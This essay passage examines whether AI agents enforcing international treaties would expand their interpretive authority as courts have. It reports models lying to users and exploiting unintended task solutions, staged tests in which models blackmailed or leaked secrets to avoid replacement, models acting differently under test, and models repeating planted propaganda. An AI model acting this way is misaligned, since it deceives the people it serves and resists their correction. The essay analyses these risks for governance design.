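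Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the enforcer more discretion. Its council has 15 members and confirms urgent changes by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. One division of its secretariat would both "interpret and clarify" the categories of forbidden research and modify their definitions, whereas judges have for decades denied that they do both.

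Neither draft gives these powers to an AI. But an office that must judge within days whether a new training method is dangerous would have good reason to use one, and whoever reviewed the AI's advice would have little time to disagree.

### Readings without litigants

Courts rule only when someone sues, which limits the number and subjects of their rulings. A treaty-following agent would have to consider the treaty before every action. *Treaty-Following AI* estimates that each agent would make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At 50,000 each, a thousand agents would make 50 million decisions a year. The European Court of Justice made fewer than 2,000 preliminary rulings in the first 25 years that it issued them.

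Most of these readings would be trivial, but some would address questions that nobody would pay to litigate, such as whether the lake treaty protects nesting birds. According to the demand explanation, courts expand their authority where people have money or a cause at stake, whereas the agents' readings would cover everything the agents did.

An AI enforcer would also lack an opponent. In a lawsuit, the losing side argues for the narrower reading and then complains publicly about the result. When an AI agent declines a task because of a doubtful reading, the only person who notices may be the official who gave the instruction, and she may just try something else.

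The need to save computing power would concentrate interpretation in fewer agents again. A full legal analysis before each action would take a lot of computing power, so *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could reuse the stored reasoning of agents that had met similar situations, or consult specialised agents for legal advice. If thousands of agents adopted one adviser's answers, that adviser would have more interpretive authority than any of them.

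A shared system would depend less on complaints if the parties let it monitor them continuously, as inspectors would monitor large groups of chips under the draft AI treaties. It would then resemble the IAEA, which starts its own inspections. An AI inside a tribunal would still need parties to bring cases, though cheaper proceedings might encourage them to bring more.

### Dispositions in place of careers

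A model has no reputation among lawyers to protect and no term to renew, but it does have dispositions that its developers trained into it, sometimes unintentionally. Scher and colleagues point out that current models exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and conclude that today's training methods do not produce robustly aligned agents. An enforcer that overstepped its instructions in this way could expand its mandate even if it did not want power. Their examples come from general-purpose models, not models interpreting an agreement, so they are only indirect evidence of how an AI would interpret its own jurisdiction.

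Models have also protected their own position. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models, working as agents, resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often against direct orders. The situations were staged, but governments would also threaten to replace an enforcer if they disliked its rulings.

If each state ran its own agent, the agents would be more likely to defer too much to their governments than to expand their own authority. Governments would probably want agents that choose the most favourable defensible reading of an agreement, as their own lawyers do, rather than the reading a neutral judge would choose. Two countries' agents could then apply the same clause differently. An agent trained to please its users might also accept an unlikely account of the facts because it permitted what they wanted.

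A sophisticated agent could even conclude that the treaty does not bind it, because it is not a signatory and international law does not clearly treat it as an organ of the state. Courts that rule on their own jurisdiction usually find that they have it, but a loyal agent would have a reason to find that it was exempt. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends closing this gap by having the treaty name the agents it covers and make each state responsible for what its agents do.

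### Acting without a compliance partner

The European Court needed national judges to apply its rulings, and those judges could refuse or set conditions. An AI agent that declines to launch a cyberattack enforces its own ruling by declining, so officials don't have to agree with its interpretation and can't delay the ruling by doing nothing. The same would be true of a shared system that controlled the parties' keys.

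A system that needs nobody's help would lack the check that stopped or moderated several of the courts. German judges, for example, used that check to push the European Court towards protecting fundamental rights. The system's designers would have to provide such a correction in some other way.

States could still avoid the agents. If an agent refused a task, the government could give the task to a person, to another department's agents or to a nominally private company. An agent that is easy to replace has little power over its government, however strictly it interprets the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether a treaty should cover every agent a state runs, and warns that states might operate hidden data centres.

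Obeying an enforcer is also different from being unable to act. Alter, Helfer and Madsen count a court as having authority when its audience recognises an obligation and takes steps to meet it. An official whose agent will not send a command has not recognised an obligation. She may think the agent's reading of the treaty is absurd and work around it the next day. A shared system could therefore have great control over what states do but little interpretive authority, until other people began to treat its readings as the meaning of the treaty.

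### Retraining with two keys

No government could order a European judge to change an interpretation, but developers can retrain a model in days or weeks. If each state ran its own agents, one government could reverse an interpretation alone and perhaps in secret, and the other parties would then have no reason to trust the agents. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore considers checking that nobody has altered an approved model, and using certified models that the parties lock against changes. Locking the agents would make them easier to trust, but the parties could then correct a bad interpretation only by joint consent.

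Suppose the two lake countries share a locked system that has to decide how many tonnes of fish a pump may take in the closed season. The treaty sets no limit, and without a cap the pump would take 50 tonnes. The country with the pump wants a cap of 40, because its boats need some of the stock to recover. Its neighbour wants 10. Between any two caps, each country prefers the one closer to its own figure.

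If the system settles on a cap of 5 tonnes, both countries prefer 10, so they turn their keys and retrain it. If it settles on 45, both prefer 40 and do the same. Any cap from 10 to 40 stands, because every change would take it further from what one of them wants. Engineers might need only an afternoon to retrain the system, but they can't do it if one country refuses to turn its key. The same unanimity rule protected the European Court, though here only two members have to agree.

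Retraining is also less exact than a treaty amendment. The governments that limited the *Barber* ruling on pensions wrote a protocol with a cutoff date, and anyone could read what it changed. Training a model on a few corrected examples can change its answers to questions the examples didn't cover. If the lake countries retrained the system to correct its interpretation on pumps, they might also change how it treats fish farms, and they would have to test it to find out.

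### The agents' own practice as evidence

Under the Vienna Convention, the parties' later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that they agree on what the treaty means. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could define this practice to include the conduct of the AI agents that apply the treaty, or even to mean primarily that conduct. The agents' readings would then converge and form an enormous, fully recorded body of practice.

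One reason for an agent to rely on the authenticated decisions of other agents is that this would make it harder to fool with planted evidence. A pro-Russian collection of websites called the Pravda network published up to 10,000 articles a day, which researchers believed was an attempt to influence language models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. A state could try to plant false records of how governments apply a treaty in the same way.

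The drawback of following earlier readings is that a small initial lean could become the settled rule. Suppose each agent, reading a clause independently, has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the broad meaning. If later agents follow the majority of the first 101 recorded readings, there is about a 98 per cent chance that they will all read the clause broadly. Their decisions would look like overwhelming practice in favour of the broad meaning but add no independent judgment to the first 101. The finding by He and colleagues that models tend to read isolated rules broadly makes this more than a theoretical worry.

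Under the Appellate Body's doctrine of cogent reasons, a later panel could at least explain why it disagreed. AI agents would leave reasoning logs, but the logs may not show how the agents reached their conclusions. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and accept as law. The models described the right method, but further questioning showed that they had relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

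It is also doubtful that the practice would be the states' own. Governments might fail to object to millions of decisions because nobody had looked at them, so their silence would be poor evidence that they agreed. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that treating agents' conduct as evidence of what states believe the law to be would be far more contested than treating it as evidence of what states do. If a treaty adopted the option anyway, the agents' readings would change what the treaty meant for governments too, giving the agents the interpretive authority they lacked when they could only refuse.

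### The case for a modest machine

Several things suggest that an AI would expand its mandate less than judges did. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent where human judges were influenced by sympathy. A model that applies a treaty's text and settled case law is less able to expand its mandate by appealing to the treaty's spirit. The parties can also test a model before they adopt it. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a hypothetical negotiation in which the parties try agents on hard cases until everyone accepts the answers. Governments cannot test judicial candidates this way. A model also gains nothing from a larger jurisdiction, whereas judges may enjoy the added influence.

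The argument from formalism holds where a rule is clear. Scher and colleagues chose numerical caps partly because numbers prevent disputes over wording, and a model that can count operations does not need to interpret a cap by its purpose. But their draft also bans work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and counting cannot determine what that covers. A formalist still has to choose a reading, and will follow an earlier expansive ruling if one exists.

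Testing helps least with the hard gaps in an agreement, which come from situations the negotiators cannot imagine. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and that a sufficiently skilled legal reasoner could offer justifications whose flaws its human supervisors could not detect. That possibility is speculative, but it grows as the system gets better at legal reasoning, the same ability that makes it worth using.

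An AI's lack of a motive to expand its authority is the weakest reassurance, because enforcement bodies have often expanded theirs without one. The judges of the SADC Tribunal explained that they were following the law, and the IAEA widened its checks because it had missed a weapons programme. An interpreter that takes a treaty's aim seriously can also expand its authority when it meets a case the drafters overlooked, without wanting anything for itself. If Alter and Helfer are right that judges grow bolder when lawyers and officials encourage them, a model unaffected by such encouragement would lack one cause of expansion. But models tend to agree with the people they serve, so it is uncertain whether an AI enforcer would be unaffected.

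### Notes from the parties

Governments could reserve the power to tell the system what a clause means, as the NAFTA ministers told arbitrators in 2001. An AI might follow such an instruction more readily than an arbitrator would, because its agents could read it from an authenticated list before their next decision and would have no professional standing to protect.

Getting the note is harder, because all the parties to a shared system would probably have to agree, and in the pump example they never would for any cap between 10 and 40. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft avoids this by letting a majority of its council change definitions and methods, while fundamental changes to an article's purpose need an amendment that every party accepts. Someone then has to decide which kind of change a proposal is. If the AI decides, it could reject the parties' correction as an improper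 amendment, which is roughly what the *Pope and Talbot* arbitrators suspected the NAFTA note was.

### Referring doubtful cases

Revolutionary France tried to stop judges from making law. A law of August 1790 directed the courts to consult the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a statute or make a new one, a procedure lawyers call the *référé législatif*. Another law that year made referral compulsory if the highest court had twice quashed rulings in a case and a third court still decided the same way.

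Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the French Civil Code, objected that a legislature ruling on a live dispute between private people is as easy to mislead as a court. Article 4 of the Code, adopted in 1804, made judges liable to prosecution if they refused to decide because the law was silent, obscure or insufficient. That left little room for voluntary referrals by judges to the legislature. Compulsory referral survived in altered forms until an 1837 law let the highest court settle the point of law itself.

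Agents could refer cases far more easily than French judges could, and the people answering them would be overwhelmed sooner. If one reading in a thousand were doubtful, the 50 million readings above would produce 50,000 referrals a year, or about 137 a day. The agents would also have to recognise when they were unsure, and a model that confidently gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question will not refer either one.

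What the agent does while waiting for an answer matters as much as the answer. If it refuses to act until it hears back, the treaty covers the case for the time being; otherwise it does not. In one of the two draft AI treaties, a training run below the ban's threshold may start if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend the period. The other, by Scher and colleagues, requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so a run cannot start without a reply.

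### Expiry dates

A time limit on each new reading would remove the advantage a shared system gets from deadlock. Suppose the cap on the lake lapsed after a year unless both countries renewed it. Without a cap, the figure would be 50 tonnes. The country with the pump wants 40, so it would renew only a cap above 30, while its neighbour would renew any cap below 50. A cap of 10 would lapse, though it would have lasted indefinitely under the two-key rule, and only caps between 30 and 40 would last.

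The expiry date therefore favours whichever party does better without the rule. On the lake, this means losing some fish, but in an agreement against dangerous AI, the looser limit could return while the two governments are still arguing about whether it is safe.

Finke recommends an expiry date for the limits themselves. Signatories would accept them for a fixed period, and an organisation set up at the start would then specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. He prefers this to a simple vote on extension, partly because companies confident that the limits were ending would spend the last months preparing to race ahead. However, the new organisation would have to decide when AI development is safe enough, which is a much larger power than interpreting a numerical limit.

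### Leaving the agreement

The right to withdraw restrains an enforcer if governments can bear the consequences of using it. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. That is short for a treaty, since only about 28 per cent of agreements in a sample of 86 had notice periods of four months or less. He adds that a signatory left with too little control over its own affairs is more likely to break the agreement.

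The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft makes leaving very hard. A state must give 12 months' notice and either place its large groups of AI chips under supervised control or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it, including by military force, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These terms make sense if the danger is as great as the drafters believe. They also leave a member that objects to the enforcer's interpretations with almost no leverage, so a majority on the council could support a broad interpretation at little risk.

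### A human court of interpretation

The last remedy is to put human judges above the AI. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes this for the documents companies write to govern their models' behaviour. Users would flag doubtful answers with a button, and the model could flag cases itself. An AI would sort the complaints, and a court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would choose which to hear. The public could submit briefs. The court would publish its reasons, which would be used to train the next model and might also be available to current ones.

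Darmon and Reed contrast their court with the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on removing posts. The board issued fewer than 250 rulings in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of decisions, and each ruling applied only to identical content in a similar context. The board's members worked part time, and Meta could reject its recommendations. Darmon and Reed expect their court to do better because a model trained on a few well-reasoned rulings can apply the principle behind them to very different cases.

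For a treaty, that advantage is also the main risk. The European Court's rulings passed through thousands of national judges, some of whom limited or ignored them. A ruling used to train a model would reach every agent at once, and no lower judge could find that it didn't apply to a particular case. The AI that sorts the complaints would also influence which questions reached the judges. The parties could reduce that problem by sending the court a random sample of ordinary decisions along with the flagged ones.

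Where to put the court would be harder to settle. Darmon and Reed want it inside the company, because the court's staff must understand the model and its rulings must change the model. Rival states would not accept a court inside one of their governments. *Treaty-Following AI* instead suggests a tribunal under the treaty, which could also rule on hypothetical cases before agents faced them. The United States condemned such advisory rulings at the WTO, but the objection is weaker here, because agents might act on a wrong reading of the treaty thousands of times before anyone brought a dispute.

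*Treaty-Following AI* accepts that such a tribunal might drift from the states' intentions until some of them withdrew. Governments could also try to stop it by leaving its seats empty. At the WTO, empty seats let governments that lost new cases escape the results, but panels kept following the Appellate Body's old rulings. Agents trained on the tribunal's rulings would also keep applying them, and there would be no judges left to correct them.
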